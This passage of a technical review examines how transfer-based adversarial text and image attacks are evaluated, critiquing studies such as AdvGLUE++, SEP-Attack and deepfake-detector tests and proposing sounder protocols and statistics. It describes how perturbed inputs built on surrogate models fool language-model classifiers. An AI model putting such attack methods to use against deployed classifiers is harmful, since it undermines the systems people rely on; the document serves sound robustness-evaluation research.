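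All five models date from 2023, so the results are now historical. On the texts made against Alpaca, GPT-4's average accuracy was 55.64%, which the paper reports as a drop of 31.97 points. GPT-4 failed to give a label in only 0.80% of cases. The table gives its accuracy by task. The second of MNLI's two test sets uses kinds of writing that are absent from MNLI's training data.

| Task | Clean texts | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
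|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 87.4% | 77.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.9% | 23.1% | 68.8% | 51.0% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 83.0% | 65.7% | 47.4% | 71.4% |
| Inference (MNLI, second set) | 81.2% | 61.7% | 31.5% | 61.9% |
| Inference (QNLI) | 87.8% | 57.5% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Inference (RTE) | 94.4% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 51.8% |
| Average | 87.6% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 63.3% |
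| Missing answers | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

GPT-3.5 averaged 49.2% accuracy on Alpaca's texts, 50.4% on Vicuna's and 59.7% on StableVicuna's. Wang and colleagues conclude that Alpaca's texts transfer best, but this depends on including QQP. Without that task, GPT-4 averages 62.1% on Alpaca's texts and 57.0% on Vicuna's, and Vicuna's texts also become harder than Alpaca's for GPT-3.5. When the paper's success rates for each attack method are weighted equally, Vicuna's texts succeed against GPT-4 46.8% of the time and Alpaca's 43.5%. StableVicuna is the weakest surrogate on all of these measures, but neither Alpaca nor Vicuna is clearly the strongest.

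The QQP result is suspicious. On the human-checked QQP texts in AdvGLUE, GPT-4 scored 92.2%, about the same as on clean text. On Alpaca's QQP texts it scored 23.1%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Replacing a word in one of two duplicate questions can easily turn them into different questions, which makes "no" the right answer, but the evaluation counts it as an error. If that happened often, a better model should do no better than a weaker one, and might do worse. The results fit this pattern, since GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by 6.4 points on clean QQP texts but scores below it on all three perturbed sets. The paper's description of how AdvGLUE++ was built mentions no human check like AdvGLUE's, so some of the reported transfer probably reflects changed labels.

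The published drops seem to compare each of the three new sets with one fixed score, not with the clean versions of its own texts. For every set, adding the drop to the accuracy gives 87.6% for GPT-4 and 79.1% for GPT-3.5, which are the clean averages from the AdvGLUE experiment. The sets differ greatly in size (for QQP, 1,080, 5,701 and 4,602 texts), so their originals are unlikely to have identical clean averages.

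AdvGLUE++ was still in use in late 2025, when *Decomposed Trust* (2025) applied it to compressed language models. That paper calculates the accuracy drop by pairing each perturbed text with its original, so a clean text must appear once for each of its perturbed versions. This repetition matters in AdvGLUE++, where the StableVicuna set for QNLI has 7,734 texts made from at most 1,000 originals. A few originals that are easy to perturb could dominate such a set.

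### Ten tries per text

*SEP-Attack*, which appeared in April 2026, is a more recent test with mostly older targets. Liu and colleagues took 500 test texts from each of four datasets and reported the clean accuracy of all five local models, which many papers on text attacks leave out:

| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.7% | 88.8% | 97.8% | 83.6% | 94.6% |
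| AG News | 93.0% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Yelp | 97.1% | 95.7% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 85.6% |

ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the CNN were the surrogates for both the large language models and BERT, which makes BERT a useful comparison.

| Target | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, attack success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, attack success |
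|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

Llama-3-8B classified 408 of the 500 clean AG News texts correctly (81.6%), and the attack caused it to misclassify about 158 of those. If the texts it misclassified when clean are still misclassified under attack, its accuracy falls to 50.0%.

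All three language models were harder to fool than BERT. They may be more robust, or they may have less in common with the surrogates, and only a direct attack on them could distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues do not give the prompt or explain how they scored unreadable replies. Both could affect the results, especially on AG News, where the language models' clean accuracy is 11 to 18 points below BERT's. A prompt that does not clearly distinguish business from technology news would produce many errors on clean text and many borderline answers that are easy to flip.

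An attack counts as successful here if any of up to ten perturbed versions of a text fools the target, which raises the success rate. If each of K versions succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, or 69% for p = 0.11 and K = 10. The published rate doesn't show how many of the ten versions worked, so Llama-3-8B's 38.7% on AG News could reflect an average success rate per version anywhere from 3.9%, if one in ten worked on each fooled text, to 38.7%, if all ten did.

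Both ends of that range matter to somebody. An attacker who can post ten versions of a message needs only one to get through, so the 38.7% describes that threat well. An attacker with one try faces the lower figure, whatever it is. Lan and colleagues define a rate for each case:

Success per text = texts with at least one successful version / all eligible texts

Success per version = successful versions / all versions tried

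The eligible texts are those the target labelled correctly when clean. A study that allows several tries should report both rates and give the random-change control the same number of tries.

BERT's clean accuracy of 96.7% on film-review sentences is surprisingly high, since Jin and colleagues measured 86.0% in the TextFooler paper. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of more than ten points. This BERT matches their 90.9% on IMDB and scores slightly lower than theirs on AG News, so it isn't better in general. The simple CNN reaches 94.6% on the film-review sentences, almost six points above ALBERT.

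The two papers may have divided the dataset into training and test texts differently, and one division may be easier. Some test sentences may also have been in the models' training data, either directly or through another collection of the same reviews. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but searching the training data for the 500 test sentences would test the second. If the models had seen the sentences, the drop under attack would be hard to interpret, because a model that has memorized an exact sentence can stop answering correctly when any word changes.

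### Network records written out as text

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* tests more combinations of language model and dataset than either of these studies, but each of its inputs is a record of one network connection rather than ordinary prose. The language model classifies the connection as normal traffic or some kind of attack. A template turns the record's numbers into text for the language model, such as "Duration 30s, 1024B out, 512B in", while the surrogate takes the numbers themselves as input.

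The study used five datasets and seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned for the task. It set the temperature to zero and dropped combinations in which the language model could barely do the task, leaving 27. Replies that matched no label counted as errors, so an attack that turned a clean answer into an unreadable one counted as a success.

For eight of the combinations, the study compared three kinds of surrogate. The mean success rate was 0.496 for a small neural network and about 0.50 for both the decision trees and logistic regression. These similar rates could mean that all three surrogates find the same important features, or that the language models are sensitive to almost any change, in which case the choice of surrogate hardly matters.

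A control on Llama-3-8B that changed the same features at random, within the same limit, favors the second explanation. The rates below are success rates with the standard prompt format.

| Dataset | Attack built on decision trees | Random changes | Random as a share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.607 | 0.452 | 74% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.126 | 0.089 | 71% |

The attack beat random changes in all six paired runs, so the surrogate contributed something, but random changes alone did nearly three quarters as much damage. When the same records were in JSON, random changes did at least as well as the attack in every run. The study attributes this reversal to models having been trained on the standard format, but it used Llama-3-8B without any such training. The HIKARI-2021 rates are far below 0.458, the average over several limits that the study's main results give for the same model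 and dataset.

Success also depended little on the size of the changes. Raising the limit from 1% to 50% of each feature's range increased average success by less than five points on two datasets and by 10 to 12 points on the other three. In the early image experiments, by contrast, enlarging a perturbation could raise the error from 5.9% to 43%. Changing "1024" to "1031" gives a language model different tokens, which perhaps disrupts it almost as much as a large change would.

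As with prose, the target reads these records as tokens, and a small edit can change several tokens at once. Unlike synonyms, numbers have a natural distance, so the evaluator can make a change larger or smaller. The template stays the same in every record, and only the values change. Validity depends on whether the altered record describes traffic that could exist and would still carry out the attack, rather than on whether a sentence keeps its sentiment. The study did not check this fully. Some packet counts became fractions, and on one dataset, rounding them to whole numbers reduced success by 22% to 26% when the changes were large.

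The models also share less knowledge that an attack can exploit. A surrogate and a language model both learn from ordinary text that "awful" is negative, but a language model has no similar way to learn how many bytes an intrusion sends. The tree surrogate and the language models gave the same label to only 25% to 68% of the clean records. So the success of the linear surrogate is weak evidence that a linear surrogate would work as well on film reviews. The word-count attack of Yuan and colleagues, which used no neural surrogate, is more relevant, although its targets were older classifiers.

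### Targets from 2025 and 2026

Published transfer tests lag well behind the models that people use. The newest language model in *SEP-Attack* is from 2024. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* uses a surrogate about the size of the original BERT and more recent targets, all available by spring 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. None of these tests covers a leading chat model of 2026, so their transfer rates are not estimates for current systems.

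A low success rate on a newer model can also mean that the attack is out of date. Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using only texts that each model had first classified correctly. PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model makes typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases without guidance, succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts in any dataset. Their own method rewrites a text in up to eight rounds with feedback from the target, and it succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts. GPT-4o had looked almost invulnerable only because PromptAttack was weak. (The higher figures need a check of their own. When the researchers read texts from a simpler version of their method, many spam messages had shrunk to fragments, which Llama-3-70B still rated as highly similar to the originals.)

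Sultana and colleagues then tried the saved texts on other classifiers. They report clean accuracies of 90.16% for spam and 100% for both fake news and toxic comments. They measured these only on spam, fake and toxic texts, so a classifier that called every comment toxic would also score 100%. A before-and-after comparison needs clean accuracy measured on texts of every label.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano, the most recent chat models with results on deliberately misleading text. GPT-4o rewrote mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, at three levels of disguise, and the models had to recognize them as mathematics. GPT-5's accuracy was 98%, 98% and 64%, and GPT-5-Nano's was 93%, 64% and 34%. The problems have known correct labels, and the disguise reduced the smaller model's accuracy more. But nobody searched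 for texts that fool a surrogate, so the results measure robustness rather than transfer.

Lan and colleagues ran a transfer test on decision models of late 2026. Unlike a chat model, a decision model takes an instruction and a list of options and returns a choice or a probability without writing any text, which avoids most problems with unreadable replies. The researchers generated 10,093 perturbed texts against one decision model, Jev, and sent them to five others. Two chat models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked the labels, and a text passed only if both gave the original answer. The table shows success per text, with and without this check, over all tasks and for 50 film-review sentences.

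| Model | All tasks | All tasks, checked | Film reviews | Film reviews, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (surrogate) | 69.7% | 36.6% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% | 77.6% | 38.8% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% | 68.1% | 31.9% |

The check removes more than half of the apparent transfer to every target except Bosun. Over all tasks, Bosun looks the most robust of the five targets without the check and the least robust with it. For the other four targets, between 26% and 41% of the successes survive the check, compared with 53% for Jev. This fits AdvGLUE's earlier finding that texts that fool several models are more likely to have lost their label.

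AutoTrust has the lowest checked rate of the five targets. This is unexpected because its developers trained part of it to imitate Jev, so texts that fool Jev should transfer to it especially well. Similar training evidently does not guarantee high transfer. However, each model's rate covers only the texts that it got right when clean, so the five targets are not compared on identical sets.

The checked rates are probably too low, for two reasons. First, texts whose perturbed versions all failed the check stay in the denominator and count as resisted attacks. Second, because the checkers are themselves language models, the check discards valid texts that fool either one. It therefore favors perturbations that other language models can resist, whereas AdvGLUE's filter kept texts that had fooled several models. People could estimate how many valid texts the check discarded by reading a random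 sample of the rejected ones.

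## Stricter test protocols, 2022 to 2026

Transfer rates for image attacks, like those for text attacks, were hard to compare across papers because the papers used different images, models, perturbation sizes and amounts of computation. Several groups have since rerun many attacks under common conditions, and others have proposed rules for choosing the surrogate, the test inputs and the perturbation size. Nearly all of this work is on images or malware, but much of it also applies to text.

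### Old attacks rerun on equal terms

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 image attacks and 25 models. Ten of the models act as both surrogates and targets, and the other 15 only as targets. Every attack perturbs the same 5,000 photographs, all of which the targets classify correctly. An attack may change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

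One unfair practice was to compare attacks that used different amounts of computation. At each step, an attack called VT calculates the gradient on 20 noisy copies of the image and averages the results. When Li and colleagues gave a plain attack the same noise and the same number of gradient calculations, it transferred better than VT. Two other attacks, IR and TAIG, also transferred less well than plain attacks that used equal computation. Averaging probably explains most of the three attacks' success.

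Earlier papers also tested new ideas with a very simple optimizer, the routine that updates the image at each step. Li and colleagues replaced it with a stronger one that uses momentum, adds noise, randomly shifts and resizes the image, and drops patches of the perturbation. The table covers four methods that retrain the surrogate, a ResNet-50, to make its attacks transfer better. It gives the average accuracy of nine other models on the perturbed images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

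| Surrogate | Simple optimizer | Stronger optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| RFA | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| DRA | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.4% | 27.1% |
| LGV | 74.8% | 31.8% |

With the simple optimizer, all four methods helped, and RFA, which hardens the surrogate, worked best. With the stronger optimizer, RFA and DRA did worse than no retraining, and MoreBayesian, which attacks many slightly different versions of the surrogate, worked best. NAA, an attack that disrupts the features inside the surrogate, also lost its advantage with the stronger optimizer. Averaged over ten surrogates, NAA lowered the targets' accuracy to 72.7% with the simple optimizer, compared with 91.6% for the plain attack. With the stronger optimizer, accuracy fell to 42.6% under NAA and 42.4% under the plain attack.

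When a study tests only a few models, the choice of models can also determine which attack ranks higher. FIA, an attack similar to NAA, outperformed NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19, two older designs, but did worse with the other eight surrogates. Many studies also fed perturbed images straight into the target, although deployed models usually resize and crop their input first. Restoring that step raised the targets' accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8% in one test.

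Most of these rules have an equivalent in text. The amount of work corresponds to the number of queries to the surrogate, and the optimizer corresponds to the search method. A paper that proposes a new way to choose synonyms should test it with a strong search as well as a simple greedy one. Preprocessing may matter more for text than for images, because a target may convert its input to lower case, correct the spelling or truncate it after a fixed number of tokens. Any of these can remove an edit before it reaches the model. The stronger optimizer itself doesn't carry over to text, because it relies on resizing the input.

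In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sorted more than a hundred image attacks into six classes and compared the attacks within each class under common settings. Among attacks that change how the gradient is calculated, many newer ones were weaker than VMI-FGSM (VT with momentum). VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, and 10 of the 21 attacks listed after it scored lower, one of them only 31.4%. Some papers had compared attacks that transform the image with attacks that only change the gradient calculation, although transforming the image usually helps more.

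These comparisons also have weaknesses. They fix the number of steps at ten, but VMI-FGSM calculates many gradients per step, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation that Li and colleagues had objected to. Each average includes the surrogate among its 13 models. Excluding it lowers the average for I-FGSM, a basic attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step, from 27.7% to 21.7%.

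The review's success rate also counts every wrong label, including those on images the target already mislabeled when clean. All 27 gradient attacks have success rates between 39.7% and 49.7% on one hardened target, while their rates on another defended target range from 5.9% to 86.7%. The hardened target probably mislabels nearly 40% of the clean images. If its clean error is 38%, for example, I-FGSM's 39.7% success rate means that the attack overturned fewer than 3% of the target's correct answers.

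### What the attacker and the defender share

Even when attacks are compared on equal terms, testers must still decide which surrogate to assume an attacker has. The DUMB scheme sorts tests into eight cases by whether attacker and defender share each of three things: the source of the training data, the model architecture and the class balance (the proportion of training examples with each label). The grid describes the surrogate in each case for a hypothetical target, a BERT sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

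| Training data | Architecture | Same class balance | Different class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | C1: BERT, Yelp, 50% positive | C2: BERT, Yelp, 80% positive |
| Same | Different | C3: LSTM, Yelp, 50% positive | C4: LSTM, Yelp, 80% positive |
| Different | Same | C5: BERT, IMDB, 50% positive | C6: BERT, IMDB, 80% positive |
| Different | Different | C7: LSTM, IMDB, 50% positive | C8: LSTM, IMDB, 80% positive |

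Evaluators using C1 should state whether the surrogate is the target itself, which makes the test a direct attack, or a separately trained twin, which gives the base transfer rate.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the scheme to five detectors of deepfakes, images in which software has altered or generated a person's face. They tested only the four odd-numbered cases, in which the class balance is matched, and their C1 is a direct attack. In the table, PGD is a common attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, and FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step.

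| Case | Success rate of PGD | Success rate of FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99.6% | 71.7% |
| C3 | 89.8% | 56.5% |
| C5 | 65.1% | 48.4% |
| C7 | 66.7% | 49.2% |

The last two rows, C5 and C7, don't quite test what the scheme calls for. As the paper describes them, all the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF. The surrogate and target therefore still share their training data, and the test images are unfamiliar to both. That makes C5 a direct attack too, so it is odd that PGD did slightly worse there than in C7. The rates also include errors the detectors would make without an attack. These are probably common on Celeb-DF, since a score for how well the detectors separate real from fake images falls from 95.4 on FaceForensics++ to 79.8 on Celeb-DF.

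The grid is still useful because a defense can work in one case and fail in another. When Serrano and colleagues trained the detectors on images perturbed with FGSM, FGSM's success rate fell from 56.5% to 37.1% in C3 but rose from 49.2% to 66.0% in C7.

The grid can be used for text as well as images. To fill C7 for the sentiment classifier, an evaluator would train an LSTM on IMDB reviews, use it to perturb Yelp reviews and send those to the target. Varying the class balance would also be useful, because a classifier trained mostly on positive reviews may lean towards "positive" when a text is unclear. Attacks on negative reviews would then succeed more often.

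The grid leaves out pretraining, which many text classifiers share. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) included it in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images, and estimated how much sharing each feature raises the success rate of a transferred attack when the other features stay fixed. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image at every step and tries to make a wrong label win by a margin.

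| Feature that surrogate and target share | AutoAttack (points) | CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family of architectures | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Which mismatch between surrogate and target best protects the target depends on the attack. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have suggested that training data hardly matters. For text, evaluators should add the pretrained model and the tokeniser to the grid. The tokeniser made the largest difference in Yuan and colleagues' comparison of 63 text classifiers.

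### Two rules for choosing the inputs

Mamede and colleagues calculate each success rate over the images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses 500 inputs that every surrogate and target classified correctly. Liu and colleagues had already selected images this way in 2016. Both methods prevent the target's errors on clean inputs from being counted as successful attacks.

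In the worked example on 1,000 texts, the success rate is 28.2% by the first rule and 29.9% by the second. The rates differ because the first rule counts as failures the 50 texts that only the target got right, which the attack skipped because the surrogate had already mislabeled them. A less accurate surrogate would increase the number of such texts and widen the gap between the two rates.

Requiring only the target to be right works for studying one target, and it keeps the hard inputs. But different targets are then tested on different inputs, which may explain a difference between their results. All models can be compared on the same inputs if every model must be right on them, but this becomes impractical with many models. If 60 classifiers were each right on 90% of texts and erred independently, all 60 would be right on about 0.2% of the texts. Real classifiers share many errors, so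 more texts would remain, but a common set for the 60 deepfake detectors would probably have been tiny, since most of them were trained on only one kind of deepfake.

Text evaluators who save every model's answer to every clean text can both report the rate over the target's correct answers and compare targets on the texts that all of them got right.

They should also publish the clean accuracies, even where the sampling rule implies 100%. In one experiment, *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests programs that clean up an image before a classifier labels it. It reports clean accuracies between 87.0% and 97.8% with these programs in place, so the inputs can't all be images that every system labeled correctly. Some of the reported attack success probably comes from errors the systems also make on clean images.

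### Choosing the strongest surrogate after the results

Mamede and colleagues had 60 detectors, which let them test how much the choice of surrogate matters. They averaged results over surrogates and also looked for the strongest surrogate for each image, under two rules. The "self-excluding oracle" allows any detector except the target. The "strict oracle" also excludes surrogates with the target's exact architecture and those whose training data contained all of the target's manipulated images. Under both rules, an image counts as a success if a perturbed version from any permitted surrogate fools the target.

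| Choice of surrogate | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all surrogates | 7.2% | 19.5% | |
| Strongest for each image, strict | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Strongest for each image, self-excluding | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

The strict rule still leaves 30 or 40 surrogates for each target, depending on the target's training data. With two attacks, that makes 60 or 80 perturbed versions of every image, compared with 118 under the self-excluding rule. An attacker who sent only one version of each image would do much worse than 64.5%, because the attacker can learn which version works only from the target's answers.

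Choosing the best surrogate for each review after the results are known can give a much higher success rate than picking one surrogate in advance. Suppose three surrogates each produce texts that fool the target on 20 of 100 reviews. An attacker who picks one in advance succeeds 20% of the time. Choosing afterwards gives 60% if the three sets of successes have no overlap, but still 20% if all three succeed on the same reviews. In the 60% case, a working perturbation does exist for 60 reviews, but nobody could know in advance which surrogate to use for each one.

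The worst-case figure also rises with the number of surrogates, just as a success rate rises with more tries per text. Worst cases from studies that use different numbers of surrogates therefore aren't comparable.

Mamede and colleagues state that their oracle figures are upper bounds, not the success an attacker should expect without feedback from the target. They are still the right figures for an attacker who can send every version to the target, such as one who makes several attempts per text against a language model.

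Choosing one surrogate for the whole test set after seeing the results causes a milder form of the same problem. When many surrogates are compared, the best one's score is usually due partly to luck on those particular texts. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the surrogate on one set of texts and measuring transfer on another. All of this applies equally to text.

### Matching the size of the changes

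The 2026 review let attacks change each pixel by up to 16, the limit that *Shared Vulnerabilities* warns can overstate transfer. The concern is that large changes may damage the image so much that unrelated models fail on it. To test this, its researchers ran the same attacks with limits of 16 and 4, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three ordinary classifiers as targets. These are five of the seven attacks:

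| Attack | Transfer, limit 16 | Transfer, limit 4 | Success on the surrogate, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 99.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 100% |

The attacks still worked on the surrogate at the smaller limit, so the lower rate reflects worse transfer. The smaller limit also changed the ranking, moving BFA from second place to fourth. A rate measured at a limit of 16 is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker limited to 4 would do.

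It is less certain whether damage to the image explains the high rates. PGD could also change each pixel by up to 16, and it fooled the other models only 6.2% of the time, so changes of that size are not enough alone. Larger changes can also raise transfer by moving the image past the target's decision boundary as well as the surrogate's, as in the early experiments on digits. Testing random noise at both limits would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper's main comparison has no such control. Its test with chosen wrong labels is better evidence, since damage alone rarely produces one particular label. At a limit of 16, OPS got the other models to give the chosen label 11.7% of the time, so damage does not explain all of its transfer.

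Two attacks may make changes of different sizes even under the same limit. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, compared FGSM and PGD on a malware detector that receives 30 numbers about each file. With a limit of 0.10 on the change to each number, FGSM left the detector wrong on 45.4% of files and PGD on 36.2%. But FGSM changes every number by the full limit, and PGD's changes were about a fifth smaller overall, roughly the size of FGSM's at a limit of 0.075. At that lower limit, FGSM left the detector wrong on 38.9% of files, so matching the sizes shrinks the gap from 9.2 points to 2.7. At the largest limit, 0.20, FGSM stays almost eight points ahead even when the sizes are matched.

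A text attack has at least two limits: the share of words it may replace and how similar the result must be to the original. An attack that stops at the first wrong label often changes the text less than the limits allow. Evaluators should therefore report the average share of words changed and the average similarity alongside the limits, and compare attacks where these averages are close. It also helps to run each attack at several limits, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of the words, with a random-change control at each. Human checks matter more at the looser limits, because replacing a fifth of the words in a short review can easily reverse its sentiment, whereas a large change to an image usually leaves it recognizable.

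Testing an attack at several perturbation limits can also expose a faulty experiment. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven image models on four medical datasets. Transfer between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the limit rose from 2 to 32. They conclude that success rates and perturbation size measure different things, and sensibly recommend reporting image quality and the size of the change alongside success. But the nearly constant rate has a simpler explanation. They did not fine-tune the models on the medical images, scored the whole test set and gave no clean accuracies. A model that never learned the seven skin-lesion labels would mislabel most of the pictures without any attack, since guessing is wrong 86% of the time. If a text attack transfers equally well whether it changes 5% or 20% of the words, clean accuracy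 is the first thing to check.

### How weak a surrogate can be

The malware study used a poor surrogate. Its target, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), was 88.2% accurate on clean files. The surrogate, a small neural network trained on the target's answers, was 74.0% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. FGSM still transferred. At a limit of 0.15, the target misclassified 52.9% of the perturbed files, compared with 11.8% of the clean ones, a drop in accuracy of 41.1 points. Successful transfer is therefore informative about the target even when the surrogate is weak.

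Failed transfer is harder to interpret. At the smallest limit, 0.01, PGD left the target wrong on 16.0% of files, lowering its accuracy by only 4.2 points. The target may resist small changes, the surrogate may have been too inaccurate to find the right ones, or the attack may have hardly worked on the surrogate. The surrogate's own error would show whether the attack worked on it, but the published figures don't resolve this. Alevcan and colleagues report a transferability score, which is the target's error divided by the surrogate's. This score implies a surrogate error of about 66% for both attacks at every limit, although their text describes the error as rising with the limit.

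No cutoff for clean accuracy would solve this, since attacks built on even quite inaccurate surrogates transferred well in the digit experiments by Papernot and colleagues. But low surrogate accuracy limits a text attack that skips texts the surrogate mislabels. If the surrogate is 74.0% accurate and the target 88.2%, both are right on between 62.2% and 74.0% of the inputs. The attack would then skip 16% to 29% of the texts the target labels correctly, so its maximum success rate would be between 71% and 84%, depending on the overlap.

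A better test of a surrogate is whether its perturbations do clearly more damage than random edits to another target that is known to be vulnerable. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a hardened sentiment classifier resists attack, and the perturbed texts break 8% of its correct answers. The evaluator can send the same texts to an ordinary classifier of the same design. If they break 40% of its correct answers, and random edits break 6%, the surrogate is good enough and the hardened classifier does resist these texts. If they break only 8% there too, the surrogate is too weak, and the result is almost no evidence about the hardened classifier.

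The malware study's attacks change the 30 numbers directly, and nobody turned the results back into working files. The equivalent in text would be to alter the vectors that represent words without finding words to match them. A transfer test on text should not do this, because it needs perturbed texts that somebody could send.

### What a low transfer rate proves

The main objection to relying on transfer tests is that a direct attack may succeed where transferred ones fail. For example, AutoAttack fooled the 60 deepfake detectors 99.8% of the time when it attacked them directly, but only 7.2% of the time on average when the attacks were transferred from surrogates. Mamede and colleagues warn against reading a low transfer rate as evidence of robustness.

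A poor choice of surrogate can mislead in the same way. In one test, *Shared Vulnerabilities* varies only the image encoder, the part that processes the picture, in language models that answer questions about images. Images perturbed against CLIP, an ordinary encoder, never fooled the model that used SimCLIP, a hardened one. Images perturbed against FARE, another hardened encoder, fooled it 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as a direct attack did (12.8%).

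Serrano and colleagues defend transfer tests as realistic. Attackers rarely know the inner details of a deployed model, and they often can't send it the many queries that a search needs. A transferred attack requires neither. Many outsiders could therefore use one against a hosted text classifier, whereas few could carry out a direct attack with full access, so the transfer rate is more relevant to the classifier's owner.

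The reply is a good reason to run transfer tests, but a low transfer rate still isn't evidence of robustness. It suggests only that attackers using surrogates like the ones tested will mostly fail, and attackers can pick better surrogates than the evaluator did. For text, the evaluator should include at least one classifier built on the same public pretrained model as the target, and a hardened one if the target is hardened. The result also depends on keeping the target hidden. If its weights leak or its owner starts to allow unlimited queries, the relevant rate is the one under direct attack.

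Direct attacks can also miss weaknesses, as they did with one of Papernot and colleagues' hardened digit classifiers, so a claim of robustness needs support from both tests.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* divides the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack made directly on the target. This ratio depends on how strong the direct attack is. Between two hardened classifiers, PGD transferred 13.6% of the time and OPS 13.8%. PGD succeeded directly on the target 42.0% of the time and OPS only 17.4%, so the ratios are 32% and 79%, even though the two attacks transferred almost equally often. Dividing both transfer rates by PGD's direct success rate gives 32% and 33%. For a text classifier too, the denominator should come from the strongest direct attack available, whichever attack produced the transferred texts.

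## Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even a strict protocol tests only a sample of texts. Another 1,000 reviews from the same source would give a somewhat different transfer rate, and two surrogates with similar rates might change order. A 95% confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for all texts of that kind.

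### From significance tests to error bars

Language researchers have long known that comparing two results on the same texts requires a test that does not assume they are independent. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) found that common tests did assume this, which often made real differences look less significant than they were. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) found that only 63 of 180 experimental papers at a leading conference in 2017 reported a significance test, and 21 of those did not name it.

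A statistical test is of little use if the sample is too small, so Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, asked researchers to calculate power, the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. They estimated that a comparison on SST-2's 1,821 test sentences had the customary 80% power only for improvements of at least 1.02 points over the best model. Papers that claimed improvements on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points.

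Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied these methods to language models and gave formulas for paired results, related questions and sample size. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which is less certain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of an international network of governments, recommends power analysis but doesn't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results.

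### The target's drop, text by text

In the 1,000-text example, the target's results before and after the attack form four groups:

| Target on the clean text | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 632 | 248 | 880 |
| Wrong | 8 | 112 | 120 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The 632 texts count as correct in both accuracies and the 112 as wrong in both, so they cancel out of the difference. With b texts lost and c recovered out of N,

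accuracy drop = (b − c)/N = (248 − 8)/1,000 = 24.0 points

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce this imbalance. If the attack had no overall effect on accuracy, a text whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so b and c should both be near 128. The test statistic is

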